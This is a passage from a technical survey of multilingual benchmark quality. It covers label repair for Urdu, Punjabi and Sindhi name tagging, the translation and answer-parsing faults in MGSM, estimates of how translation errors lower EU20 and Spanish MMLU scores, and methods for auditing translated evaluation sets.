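The method first uses GPT-4o to correct word boundaries, because writers in these scripts use spaces inconsistently and a misplaced space can split a name. A program then marks every other occurrence of any name that the annotators marked at least three times. For Punjabi, this second step lowered the score on the validation sentences, which are used to choose between versions.

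Ehsan and Solorio then ran ten rounds of self-training. In each round, they trained XLM-R on the current labels and used it to predict names in all the training sentences. They kept a predicted name only if the model gave it a high probability and the word's attention score, a number computed inside the model, was in the top tenth of its sentence. They then used a second copy of XLM-R, trained on all three languages, to choose which combination of new names to add. After the ten rounds, they selected the one with the best validation score.

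| | Names in training data, before | Names in training data, after | Validation F1, original | Validation F1, spacing corrected only | Validation F1, final | Test F1, original | Test F1, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu | 35,631 | 44,677 | 76.3 | 77.1 | 80.7 | 84.6 | 88.6 |
| Punjabi | 6,987 | 8,679 | 79.4 | 81.1 | 80.2 | 81.3 | 82.7 |
| Sindhi | 28,198 | 29,139 | 86.7 | 87.1 | 89.1 | 87.9 | 89.4 |

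These gains show that the final training data produce a model closer to human judgment, because Ehsan and Solorio kept the validation and test sets out of the automatic process, and Ehsan revised their labels by hand. An expert linguist who labelled 100 sentences from each set agreed with him almost completely (kappa between 0.94 and 0.98). If a model had also labelled the test sentences, the gains would mean very little, since a model trained on its own output naturally agrees with itself.

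Higher scores don't show that the added names are correct, because training data can improve overall while containing many new mistakes, if the correct additions help more than the wrong ones hurt. No one checked a sample of the additions, and the paper says that counts alone can't confirm them. The Urdu numbers give some reason for caution. The program added 9,046 names to the training sentences, an increase of 25%, while revision by hand changed the number in the test sentences only from 4,688 to 4,696. The original annotators may have worked more carefully on the test sentences, or the program may have marked many things that are not names.

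The 1.4-point gain on the Punjabi test sentences may come from correcting the spacing rather than from the new names, since correcting the spacing alone gave a higher validation score than the finished method. The paper has no test score for the spacing-only version and doesn't report how much F1 varies between training runs, which matters for gains this small. The Urdu gain of 4.0 points is much more convincing, since most of the validation improvement came after the spacing step.

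Native speakers could settle the question by judging a few hundred of the added names in each language. Until they do, the corrected sentences are reasonable training material but a poor evaluation set, because XLM-R proposed many of the new labels and its mistakes among them would be scored as correct.

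## How much of the gap between English and other languages comes from the test questions?

A model can lose points on a translated test even when the labels are right. MGSM is a set of 250 school maths problems whose labels are numbers, nearly all of them correct. When a team at Google ran eleven models on it for *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, GPT-5 solved 97.6% of the problems in English and 95.2% in Swahili, but only 80.0% in French. Eight of the eleven models did worse in French than in Swahili, although models have far more French text to learn from.

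The team found two faults. The scoring program misread some answers, and some translations had changed the problem. Fixing these separately and together gave GPT-5 the following French scores:

| | Original scoring program | New scoring program |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Corrected questions | 88.0% | 98.4% |

Reading the answers properly added 10 points to the French score, and correcting the questions added another 8.4. English also rose, from 97.6% to 99.6%, because the team repaired some of the English questions. The gap between English and French therefore shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2, which is three questions out of 250. French was the extreme case; averaged over all ten languages, GPT-5's gap fell from 5.4 points to 0.4.

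### Misread answers

The original program came from Kaggle, a website that hosts datasets and benchmarks. For French, it looked for the word *Réponse* ("answer"), deleted the commas in the text after it and kept the last number, treating a full stop as a decimal point. This works for English, where "2,000" means two thousand, but a French reply may use "2.000" or "2 000". The program read these as 2 and 000, so it marked correct answers wrong.

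The new program takes the last number in the reply, drops a final ",00" or ".00", and deletes all remaining commas, full stops and spaces. It works because every MGSM answer is a whole number, but it would turn "18.0" into 180. The Google team warns that the program needs revising for other tasks.

Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, tried the corrected test on 20 models and found that the new program sometimes gave a point for a number at the end of a reply that was not the model's answer. They replaced the program with a majority vote of three language models that read the whole reply. It is hard to tell how reliable these judges are. On questions from another test that have years as answers, the paper reports that the judges agreed with exact matching more than 99.9% of the time, but it also reports agreement of only 71.9% to 82.7% for East Asian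 languages, which it attributes to the matching program.

The largest scoring error was in Bengali. Models often answered in Bengali digits, and the scoring program marked ১৮ wrong because it didn't match "18". Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, scored 45.2% in Bengali and 98.4% in English. Converting the Bengali digits to Arabic ones raised its Bengali score on the original questions to 86.4%, a gain of 103 questions. Correcting the questions raised it to 91.2%.

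The corrected questions and the corrected program have to be used together. For Gemini 2.5 Pro in Bengali, either one alone added 1.2 points, and both together added 8.4. The Bengali scores of both Gemma models fell slightly when the team combined the new questions with the old Kaggle program, possibly because the new questions use Bengali digits and so encourage the model to answer in them. A researcher who downloads the corrected questions but keeps the Kaggle program will still find gaps between languages that aren't real.

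### Questions that changed in translation

One English problem says that a glass costs $5 but every second glass costs 60% of the price. In the German version, every glass after the first costs 60%. Sixteen glasses cost $64 by the English rule and $50 by the German one. In another problem, an orange costs 5 less than a watermelon, but the German translation says five times less. If the watermelon costs $45, the orange costs $40 in English and $9 in German. A model that reads the German correctly is marked wrong on both problems, while one that has memorized the English answers is marked right.

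The English originals had faults too, and the team reworded 22 of the 250. Most were ambiguous. For example, in a question about how many fish two people caught, it is unclear whether starfish count. One was wrong because it makes Adrien's salary 30% higher than Lylah's, while the expected total of $95,200 requires Lylah's to be 30% lower than Adrien's. The original wording gives a total of about $99,077.

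To find the faulty translations, the team put every question to several models. When most of the strong models failed a translated question, Gemini 2.5 Pro translated it again and checked that the new version kept all the relevant facts. The models then tried the new version. If they still failed, the team repeated the process or, if the English was ambiguous, reworded the original using suggestions from Gemini. The team released the revised dataset as MGSM-Rev2.

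### Does repairing only the failures inflate the scores?

This procedure changes only the questions that strong models fail and keeps changing them until the models succeed, so it will raise the scores of strong models whether or not the original translations were wrong.

Suppose strong models fail 15 of the 250 Swahili questions. Ten are mistranslated, and the other five are correct but use words that the models don't know. Rewriting all 15 until the models solve them raises the score from 94% to 100%. If a Swahili speaker corrected only the mistranslations, the score would rise to 98%. Rewriting the other five removes evidence of a real gap.

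The team had a model sort the changes in MGSM-Rev2 by type. The largest group made questions clearer or more precise, ahead of those that corrected wrong numbers or facts. Many of the clearer versions fix real ambiguities, but some probably made sound questions easier. The strongest models' near-perfect scores on MGSM-Rev2 are close to what the acceptance rule guarantees, so they are weak evidence that these models do maths equally well in every language.

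The published scores limit how large the bias can be. The new scoring program added 10 points in French without changing any questions, so the bias doesn't affect those points. If every rewritten French question had originally been sound, GPT-5's French gap would be 9.6 points instead of 1.2. In Swahili it would be 4.4 instead of 1.2. The true values are probably much nearer the lower figures, because some of the errors, such as the price of the orange, are obvious. Native speakers could narrow the range by comparing the old and new versions with the English, without knowing which is which, and marking any version that changes the problem.

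The procedure also misses errors that strong models can work around. One German translator wrote "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday", but most models inferred the intended day, and the team found the mistake only by reading the question. Such errors may still lower weaker models' scores.

### Small models still do worse in Swahili

The table gives the gap to English in percentage points, before and after both repairs.

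| Model | French, before | French, after | Swahili, before | Swahili, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 7.6 | 1.2 | 10.8 | 4.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.6 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.2 | 4.0 | 13.2 | 12.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 13.2 | 2.0 | 22.0 | 18.4 |

On the original test, Gemma 3 12B looked slightly worse in French than in Swahili. The repairs removed most of its gap with English in French but almost none in Swahili. The four weaker models now all do clearly worse in Swahili than in French. The faults had hidden this pattern, which one would expect from the amount of text in each language.

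Bajpai and colleagues' results agree with these where the two studies overlap. Averaged over the ten languages, their gap for GPT-OSS 20B on the corrected test is 3.8 points, the same as in the Google team's scores. The gap is 0.4 points for Gemini 3 Flash, a newer model, and 24.7 points for the very small Gemma 3 1B.

A small gap can also mean that a model does equally badly in every language. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 54.0% outside English in Bajpai and colleagues' test and did about as badly in English, but it averaged 98.5% outside English in the Google team's test. The prompts probably explain the difference, since the Google team asked for reasoning steps before the answer and Bajpai and colleagues asked only for an answer.

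MGSM-Rev2 covers only the original MGSM languages. *MGSM-Pro* (Xu, Uemura et al., 2026) uses the original MGSM and AfriMGSM, a version in African languages. With its reasoning set to the minimum, Gemini 3 Pro solved 98.0% of the original problems in English, 97.6% in Swahili, 90.7% in French, 87.5% in Amharic, 86.3% in Yorùbá and 77.8% in Twi. GPT-5, with the same setting, solved 96.8% in English and 46.8% in Twi. French scored below Swahili, as it does with the uncorrected questions, but bad translations are unlikely to explain GPT-5's 50-point gap between English and Twi, because half of the questions would have to be unusable.

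Xu and colleagues also changed the numbers in the problems, which tests whether models had memorized the originals. GPT-4.1 fell from 96.4% to 81.5% in English and from 91.5% to 79.8% in Swahili, so the gap narrowed from 4.9 points to 1.7. The average gap between English and Swahili for the five proprietary models in the main comparison narrowed by only about one point. Memorized English answers may therefore explain a little of the gap, but the team had also made new Swahili versions of the questions, which could have narrowed it too.

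### Machine-translated tests in EU languages

Many multilingual tests are unedited machine translations. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* examines EU20, a collection of English tests that DeepL translated into 20 official languages of the European Union. The analysis uses three of these tests: GSM8K, the school maths set from which MGSM comes; ARC, multiple-choice science questions; and MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The sample has 651 pairs of one question and one language. Eight models answered the ARC and MMLU questions, and seven of them also answered the GSM8K questions.

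Some translation errors make a question unanswerable. In a Slovenian item from MMLU, two different answer options, "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong", became identical. In a Danish maths problem, a distance of 2 miles became 3 km. Errors in the English original can also carry over. An ARC question that said "plants" instead of "planets" became a German question about plants.

To separate these causes, the researchers, most of them in Dresden, had language models mark errors in the translations and GPT-5.2 mark faults in the English. They then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the chance of a correct answer:

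$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = c + b_E E + b_T T + b_S S$$

Here p is the chance that the model answers the translated question correctly. E is 1 if the model answered the English original correctly, T is 1 if the translation has at least one marked error, and S is 1 if the English has a marked fault. Otherwise each is 0. The regression estimates a weight b for each, and c is the sum of three constants, one each for the language, the test and the model. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which can be any number while p stays between 0 and 1. The regression includes E because long or obscure questions are probably harder both to translate and to answer. Without E, the weight for T would reflect some of that difficulty.

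The tested models were 6.8 percentage points less likely to answer a question correctly when GPT-5.2 had marked an error in the translation than when it had marked none in a comparable translation (95% interval 3.1 to 10.6). When three other language models marked the same translations, the estimated drops were between 5.6 and 7.5 points. The drops were larger, from 6.1 to 10.7 points, among questions that a model had answered correctly in English. Errors in the English text were associated with a drop of about 3.5 points, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero.

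The models answered 73.0% of the questions correctly in English and 58.9% in translation, a gap of 14.1 points. GPT-5.2 marked errors in the questions behind 63% of the translated answers. Multiplying that share by the 6.76-point loss on those questions gives an overall loss of about 4.3 points, so translation errors account for an estimated three tenths of the gap.

The real share may be smaller. In an appendix, the Dresden team used the regression to predict each model's score if no translation had errors. The predicted gain was 2.0 to 2.5 points with GPT-5.2's marks, about half of the 4.3, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The gain was 1.1 to 1.4 points with LLaMA-4's marks and 3.6 to 4.6 with Mistral-Large's. The intervals for GPT-5.2 and LLaMA-4 included zero.

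Two weaknesses of the method push the estimate in opposite directions. One right or wrong answer in English is a crude measure of a question's difficulty, so the method probably still attributes some of the effect of difficulty to translation errors. Automatic error annotations also only partly match those of professional translators, and mistakes of this kind usually make an effect look smaller than it is.

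### Why the ranking seemed stable

The predicted ranking without translation errors was practically identical to the observed one, with a Spearman correlation above 0.999. This result was almost inevitable because the regression has a constant for each model but only one value of b_T for all of them. It therefore assumes that an error lowers every model's chance of answering correctly by the same amount, apart from small differences that arise in converting odds to probabilities, so removing the errors raises all the models' scores almost equally.

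Suppose model X scores 60% on the translations and model Y scores 58%. Errors don't affect X's score, but they lower Y's by 7 points on the 63% of questions that contain them. Without errors, Y would score 62.4% and overtake X. The regression assumes that errors lower both models' scores equally, so it would estimate a penalty of about 3.5 points for each, add 2.2 points to both scores and leave X ahead. The researchers refitted the regression on 2,500 random resamples of the questions, but every refit made the same assumption.

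Giving each model its own b_T would test this, though not very precisely. With about 620 answers per model, each estimate would be uncertain by roughly seven or eight points either way, which is as large as the effect.

The scores on MGSM are better evidence, because the Google team rescored the models on corrected questions. Correcting the French questions raised the scores of all eleven models by 7.2 to 10.0 points, with the new scoring program used both before and after. The bad French translations had lowered all the models' scores by about the same amount, much as the regression assumes.

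Misread answers lowered some models' scores more than others. On the original French test, GPT-5 came tenth out of eleven, behind its own smaller version, GPT-5 Nano. The new scoring program by itself raised GPT-5's score by 10 points, which put it ahead of Nano again, and left the two DeepSeek models' scores unchanged. Each model tends to write numbers in its own way, such as "2.000" or "2000", so misreading them changes rankings. This matters less in multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a letter.

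### An earlier result from Spanish

The idea that translation explains part of the gap predates both studies. In *Spanish and LLM Benchmarks*, Plaza, Melero and colleagues (2024) translated 1,194 MMLU questions from three categories into Spanish, once with Microsoft's Azure Translator and once with GPT-4. They then tested GPT-4 on both translations and the English originals. Two experts read every question that GPT-4 had answered correctly in English but wrongly in Spanish, corrected the translation where necessary, and ran the question again.

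| | Azure translation | GPT-4 translation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in Spanish (93 in English) | 141 | 134 |
| Right in English, wrong in Spanish | 69 | 57 |
| Of these, translation had faults | 59 | 25 |
| Of these, right after correction | 34 | 14 to 16 |

The last figure is a range because the paper's count and percentage for one category don't agree.

The correct answer to one question was the painter John Constable. Azure translated his name as *Juan Alguacil*, from the Spanish word for a constable, and GPT-4 chose Joshua Reynolds instead. Another question asked what people meant by the "American multiplication table", an old expression for the growth of the US population. Both engines translated it literally, and Plaza and colleagues say that Spanish has no equivalent.

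Correcting the Azure translations would recover at most 34 of the 1,194 questions, or 2.8 points of a 4.0-point gap. This is an upper limit because Plaza and colleagues, like the Google team, reran only failed questions, and a model that answers with some randomness will get a few of those right the second time. GPT-4's answers did have some randomness, since it answered 21 questions correctly in Azure's Spanish after getting them wrong in English, which a translation error would seldom cause. Rerunning the uncorrected questions as well would have shown how many of the 34 were due to chance.

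The Dresden paper cites Plaza and colleagues' study for a 6–13% loss of accuracy. In the study's own scores, the loss ranges from 2.3 to 8 points by category and is 3.4 or 4.0 points overall, depending on the translation.

### Why the estimates differ

The next table splits the gap in each of the three studies into its parts, in percentage points. The MGSM figures are averages over the ten languages, and the part due to faulty questions is the gain from correcting them minus the gain in English.

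| Test and model | Gap to English | Misread answers | Faulty questions | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM, GPT-5 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| MGSM, Gemma 3 12B | 10.6 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| EU20, eight models | 14.1 | not measured | 1.2 to 4.3 | 9.8 to 12.9 |
| Spanish MMLU, GPT-4 | 4.0 | not measured | up to 2.8 | at least 1.2 |

Faulty questions lower scores by one to four points in every row. The share of the gap they explain varies much more between studies, from less than a tenth to about 70%, mainly because the models differ in ability. GPT-5 could solve nearly every maths problem it understood, so almost nothing except the faults lowered its score. The EU20 models got more than a quarter of the questions wrong in English, and much of their drop on the translated questions probably came from weakness in those languages.

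The studies also count errors differently. The Google team changed only questions that most strong models had got wrong, so each repair could recover nearly a full point on that question. The Dresden team counted any marked error, including awkward phrasing, so it found errors in a large share of questions but a small average effect per error. DeepL, Azure and the professional translators behind MGSM also make different mistakes, and Spanish is one of the easiest languages for a translation engine.

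Low-resource languages could differ from all of these. Most EU languages have standard spelling, plenty of published text and good commercial translation engines, and even Estonian and Lithuanian have far more of these than Twi or Jinghpaw. Worse engines would put errors in more questions, but models would also be weaker in these languages and would get more questions wrong even without the errors. If a fifth of the Twi questions were unusable and a model could solve half of the sound ones, the errors would lower its score by 10 points, a fifth of a 50-point gap. Plaza and colleagues also note that the relative effect could be larger or smaller than in Spanish.

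### The uncorrected tests are still in use

MGSM-Rev2 came out in November 2025, but many publications from 2026 still use the older test. *MGSM-Pro* starts from the original questions. The report on *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a model for European languages, cites the 2022 version of MGSM. The model supports six of MGSM's ten non-English languages, including French, where the faults were worst, but not Bengali, Swahili, Telugu or Thai. Its developers have released their evaluation code, so anyone can check whether it parses "2.000" as 2,000 or as 2.

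*EuroLLM-22B* also includes scores on multilingual versions of ARC and of HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a text. A 2023 project used ChatGPT to translate both tests. Volunteers later began checking the Spanish translations, and more than 60 people checked a third of the items in two months.

*Marco-MoE* (2026), a report on another family of multilingual models, lists MGSM and multilingual versions of ARC and HellaSwag among its benchmarks. As late as October, *Which Language Should a Skeleton Speak?* (2026), a study of multilingual reasoning, described MGSM, which dates from 2022, as a standard measure and extended it to Korean and several low-resource languages. New translations of the original English questions keep their ambiguities.

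Both versions are in circulation, and the same model's French score can differ by 8 points between the original test and MGSM-Rev2, even with the same scoring program. A reader comparing two models needs to know which questions and scoring program produced each score.

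## How can an evaluation set be audited, and how far can the audit be trusted?

The Google team found most of MGSM's bad questions by looking at the ones that strong models got wrong. Other methods exist, and several take less work. It makes sense to run the automatic checks first, because native speakers are scarce and their time should go to faults that programs can't find.

An earlier audit, *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), examined training text. It sampled 100 random lines from each of 205 single-language corpora, drawn from five large collections gathered automatically from the web. Fifty-one volunteers, who together knew about 70 languages, gave each line one of six codes. Three codes were for correct text, which could be a natural sentence, a single word or short phrase, or boilerplate such as a page's reference number. The other three were for wrong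 translations, text in the wrong language, and strings that are not language.

Fifteen of the 205 samples had no correct lines, and 87 were less than half correct. Developers had mostly checked the larger languages, so nobody had reported this. In mC4, one of the collections, 93% of the text was correct when languages were weighted by size, but only 72% when they were weighted equally.

Where no volunteer knew a language, a non-speaker checked the lines using dictionaries and web searches. This could take two hours per 100 lines, while an English speaker could check 100 lines of good English in less than two minutes. In ten languages from one translated collection, the non-speakers' judgments of "correct" or "not correct" matched a proficient speaker's for 79% of lines. With all six codes, they matched for only 54% (the paper reports a mean of 66%, which doesn't match its figures for the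 ten languages).

A non-speaker can find out in an afternoon that a file is useless, but would not notice that the Hausa word for "guests" is missing the hook on one of its letters. Kreutzer and colleagues asked their volunteers to be forgiving, and their audit had no code for text that is correct but unnatural or in a neighbouring dialect. Evaluation sets often have these subtler faults, so auditing one takes more steps.

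### Structural checks

In *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026) audited EU20, the machine-translated suite for which the Dresden team estimated the loss of accuracy. They checked its structure, scored the translations with a neural metric, and had language models mark errors.

The structural check compared every translated item with its English original. A program tested whether the label still pointed to the same answer option, whether any field was empty, whether the item was in the same part of the dataset, and whether it existed in all 20 languages. The labels were all in order, but the other tests found faults:

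- In HellaSwag, the test of choosing a sensible ending, 327 of the 10,042 questions had empty answer options in at least one language. DeepL had apparently stumbled over options that were fragments of sentences. The faults come to about 52 questions per language, so they can change an average score by about half a point at most.
- Evaluators often put a few solved examples before each question. In the translated versions of ARC these examples came from a mixture of its easy and hard parts, while in English they came from the same part as the question. Scores with examples are therefore not strictly comparable between English and the other languages.
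- The translated HellaSwag examples came from the test questions themselves. An item had about a 0.1% chance of appearing, with its answer, in its own prompt. This could raise even a guessing model's score by only about 0.08 points.

The team used DeepL to retranslate the empty or missing parts, left every intact field unchanged and logged each edit.

These checks take very little effort and require no knowledge of the languages, so more of them are worth adding. Comparing the options within each question would have caught the Slovenian item with two identical answers. Comparing symbols would have caught the formal logic questions in Slovenian and Estonian in which a hyphen had replaced the sign for "and". Comparing numbers would have caught the 2 miles that became 3 km in Danish. It would have missed an error in a Danish law question, where a 200-acre property later measures 200 hectares,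 about two and a half times as much, because the number stays the same.

For translation sets, a program can count unmatched quotation marks, a fault that users had reported in FLORES before Abdulmumin and colleagues began their review. It can also count the letters a language should contain, such as the hooked letters in Hausa. Searching for duplicates can reveal mislabeled files. In JW300, a collection of religious texts, 48 of the 417 language codes stood for sign languages, but the files held text in other languages, mostly English or Spanish. Kreutzer and colleagues found that the Zambian Sign Language part paired English sentences with copies of themselves.

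### Language identification

A language identifier catches text in the wrong language if it covers both languages and can tell them apart. Kreutzer and colleagues compared CLD3, a common identifier at the time, with their volunteers' codes and measured an average precision of only 40.6%. One cause of the errors was that an identifier can only choose from its own list of languages, so it assigns text in any other language to the listed language that looks most similar. For example, much of the text labelled Hawaiian in mC4 was Twi.

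They also trained a stronger identifier and used it to filter the worst corpora. The median share of good sentence pairs rose from 13.8% to 43.9%, but the filter threw away 77.5% of the good ones. That would ruin a small training corpus. In an audit, the same mistakes do less harm, because the program only selects which sentences a person looks at.

### Quality estimation as a filter

Quality estimation needs only the source and the translation, so a program can score every item and send the lowest-scoring ones to reviewers. Dawar, Karanth and colleagues (2026) tested this in *IndicDBBench* on questions about Indian government databases, which Gemini 2.0 Flash had translated from English. They scored 1,032 translations in each of five languages with CometKiwi and flagged those more than one standard deviation below the average, 408 in all. Native speakers then judged all the flagged translations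 and 200 random others per language, shuffled so that the reviewers could not tell which ones the metric had flagged.

The reviewers rejected 37.7% of the flagged translations and 5.2% of the random ones, so the flags were informative, but the metric still missed most of the errors. In Hindi it flagged 29 translations, and 11 of them were wrong. The reviewers rejected 4.0% of the random Hindi sample, which implies about 40 more errors among the 1,003 translations the metric passed. Correcting only the flagged translations would have removed 11 of about 51 errors. The proportions were similar in Bengali, Tamil and Telugu.

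CometKiwi flagged 26% of the Marathi translations, a larger share than in the other languages, probably because the Marathi translations were worse. Dawar and colleagues instead attribute the difference to how the metric scores Marathi, since models did no worse on the flagged questions. But if the metric were merely harsh on Marathi, most of the extra flags would fall on sound translations, and the reviewers would have rejected a smaller share of the flagged items than in the other languages. They rejected 37.3%, about the same as in the other languages. The estimated error rate is 12.7% in Marathi and 5.0% in Hindi.

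CometKiwi also gave normal scores, 0.75 to 0.88, to the few translations in the wrong Indian script. Back-translation caught these, because a system set to translate from Telugu produces nonsense when given another script. In back-translation, a second system translates the text back into English and a program compares the result with the original. This check missed translations that still contained English instructions from the translator's prompt, because everything in them came back as good English. CometKiwi was better at finding those.

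High scores do not guarantee good translations either. Thellmann and colleagues scored EU20 with xCOMET-XXL, a large metric related to COMET that can also mark the words it treats as errors. In all five languages they compared, the median score was higher for DeepL's unedited translation of MMLU than for Global-MMLU, for which people had edited Google's translations. DeepL's translations may have been better, or the metric may favour wording typical of machine translation, and only people who read the languages could tell which.

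### Error marking by language models

Because a score doesn't indicate what is wrong with a translation, three language models marked errors in each item in the last step of the EU20 audit. The team counted an error if at least two models had marked one of the same type. The table gives the results for the five tests, including TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The ranges are across the 20 languages.

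| Test | Median length in words | Median xCOMET-XXL score | Items without an agreed error | Expected from length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 27–44 | 0.97–0.98 | 72.6% | – |
| MMLU | 38–59 | 0.83–0.94 | 66.3% | 65% |
| TruthfulQA | 58–88 | 0.79–0.92 | 65.2% | 52% |
| GSM8K | 73–99 | 0.80–0.90 | 56.7% | 46% |
| HellaSwag | 112–183 | 0.42–0.65 | 19.3% | 26% |

HellaSwag was worst and ARC best on both measures. Results varied much more between tests than between languages, although Latvian, Estonian and Greek scored lowest overall.

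Much of this ranking comes from length, since a longer text has more chances to contain an error. The last column roughly estimates the share of items that would be clean if every test had ARC's rate of errors per word. Even then, only 26% of HellaSwag's items would be clean, and GSM8K and TruthfulQA have fewer errors per word than ARC. HellaSwag's wrong endings are also deliberately odd, and a model may wrongly flag them as bad translation. Errors per question affect a test score more than errors per word, so HellaSwag is still the right place to start repairs. But the ranking is only weak evidence that DeepL translated everyday stories worse than science questions.

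How far to trust such marks depends on how well they match a professional's. For *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, linguists marked errors in 225 EU20 items, 25 in each of nine languages. The researchers compared the marks using span F1. A span is the stretch of text that an annotator marks as one error, and two spans a and b can match if they share at least 80% of the characters of the shorter one:

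$$\frac{|a \cap b|}{\min(|a|,|b|)} \ge 0.8$$

In a German item, the linguist marked 60 characters and another annotator marked 40, with 34 in common. The spans match because 34/40 is 0.85. Each span can match only one other. Precision, recall and F1 then work as they do for names, with the linguist's spans as the labels.

Under this rule, the score depends heavily on where the boundaries of each span fall. Suppose a linguist marks ten errors and a program finds all ten places, but four of its spans overlap too little. Each of the four counts as both a false alarm and a missed error, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.60. If the linguist marks three neighbouring words as separate errors and the program marks the whole phrase once, only one of the three can match. Recall is then a third and F1 is 0.50, even though the program marked all three words.

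The linguists marked about six errors per item, with a median length of 10 characters. Most of the programs marked fewer and longer spans:

| Annotator | Spans per item | Median length in characters | Highest F1 possible with that many spans | Actual F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.2 | 19 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 7.0 | 8 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| Mistral-Large | 2.7 | 21 | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4 | 20 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
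| LLaMA-4 | 1.3 | 23 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

The fourth column is calculated from the averages. Even if all 3.2 of GPT-5.2's spans matched, they would cover only about half of the linguists' six, so GPT-5.2 did better than 0.55 suggests. LLaMA-4 and xCOMET-XXL scored far below what their counts allowed, so different span boundaries don't fully explain their low scores. Counting shared characters, which requires no matching rule, gave GPT-5.2 0.48 and LLaMA-4 0.14. The annotators evidently also disagreed about what counts as an error.

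The five programs hardly agreed even on which items contained an error, with an agreement coefficient of 0.037, where 0 is chance. The list of items sent to a human reviewer therefore depends heavily on which program made it. The EU20 audit used the three language models with the lowest F1 in the table. Its totals per test may still be about right, since xCOMET-XXL ranked the best and worst tests in the same order. But the audit's marks on individual questions are unreliable.

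Professionals don't agree closely with one another either. In Almaghout and colleagues' analysis of English–German and Chinese–English translations, two people's marks had an F1 of 0.51 under a much looser rule, which counted even a one-character overlap as a match. GPT-5.2 may therefore agree with a linguist about as well as a second linguist would. The nine-language study can't confirm this, because it had only one linguist per language.

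### Languages in which the models are weak

All nine languages in that study are official EU languages with plenty of published text. GPT-5.2's F1 was lowest in French (0.34) and highest in Slovenian (0.78), the opposite of what the amount of training text would predict. Each language had 25 items and one linguist, so this variation probably has more to do with the linguists than with the languages. The scores show no trend that could be used to estimate F1 in Twi or Jinghpaw.

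The evidence from less well-resourced languages is discouraging. Almaghout and colleagues found that in Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, four models agreed with people much less than people agreed with each other. In Maasai, agreement was very low among all annotators, human and model. About 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic. The human annotators consistently scored these zero, but the models gave them high scores despite instructions to score the wrong variety as zero.

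A model that is weak in a language will probably miss the errors that most need finding, such as a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning. A native speaker can still start from the passages it marks, but a translation it leaves unmarked has hardly been checked.

Published pass rates need the same caution. *Translate-R1* (2026), a study of when models should use translation tools, reports 98.4% fidelity for its test items in low-resource languages, after an audit by Claude Opus. Claude was told to check the language, the label format, whether the text related to the English, and whether the answer looked plausible. A translation that changed "5 less" to "five times less" could pass all four checks. In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), native speakers re-read translated test items that an automatic audit had accepted, and judged only 73.1% of them valid.

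Automatic annotators may also help check human annotators. In Almaghout and colleagues' Hindi and Thai data, two rounds of human annotation agreed no better than chance, and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed much more closely with one round than with the other. Almaghout and colleagues suggest such a gap can point to a careless round. It could also mean somebody in the better-matching round used a language model, so the next step is to ask a third person.

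### Items that models get wrong

When several strong models fail the same question, the question may be faulty. Checking for this needs no extra work once the models have run, and it finds errors that change an answer, which matter most for accuracy. The evidence is stronger if the models all give the same answer and it is marked wrong. For example, careful readers of the German problem about the price of glasses would all answer $50 instead of the reference answer, $64.

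Checking only the questions that models get wrong works badly where models are weak. GPT-5 solved 46.8% of the MGSM problems in Twi, so this method would flag 133 of the 250, and a reviewer might as well read them all. It also misses errors in questions that models still answer correctly, and changing only the failed questions raises scores, as happened in the MGSM repair. A remedy is to mix in a random sample of questions that the models answered correctly, as Dawar and colleagues did with unflagged translations, and not to tell the reviewers which are which.

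### Review by native speakers

Native speakers can find every kind of fault, but they are expensive, and the result depends on what they are asked. Dawar and colleagues asked only whether a translated question would lead a competent speaker to the same database query as the English one. Two people judged each item, and a third settled 6.3% of them. The first two agreed with a kappa between 0.67 and 0.77, much higher than the agreement among the annotators who relabelled XNLI in Hindi and Urdu.

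The guide for *SEATauBench* (2026), a benchmark in Southeast Asian languages, tells reviewers not to flag a translation only because they would have worded it differently. *XHotpotQA* (2026), a set of questions that require combining several facts, sorts errors by whether they are cosmetic, affect a metric, change the reasoning or make the label wrong. Two bilingual reviewers read each complete item, because a name can be translated well in two sentences but differently in each.

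An audit with one annotator cannot separate errors from preferences. Taguchi and colleagues' annotator marked 23 of 50 sentences in Asante Twi and accepted the other 27. All 23 may have been wrong, or 15 may have been wrong and the annotator may have simply disliked the other 8. A second annotator working independently would distinguish these cases. If all 23 were wrong, both annotators would mark the same 23. If only 15 were wrong, they would agree on those 15 and perhaps 2 others, and each would mark about 6 that the other accepted.

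The Japanese sentences show how much an audit can depend on one person's decision. FLORES+ uses the polite register throughout, although written Japanese news normally uses the neutral one. The annotator commented on this but didn't mark any sentence for wrong register, and accepted 34 of the 50 sentences, where a stricter annotator might have accepted none.

### How many sentences are enough?

Even a perfect annotator who reads only some of the sentences gets an estimate with a margin of error. If a share p̂ of n randomly chosen sentences is correct, a standard 95% interval (the Wilson interval) for the share in the whole set is

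$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

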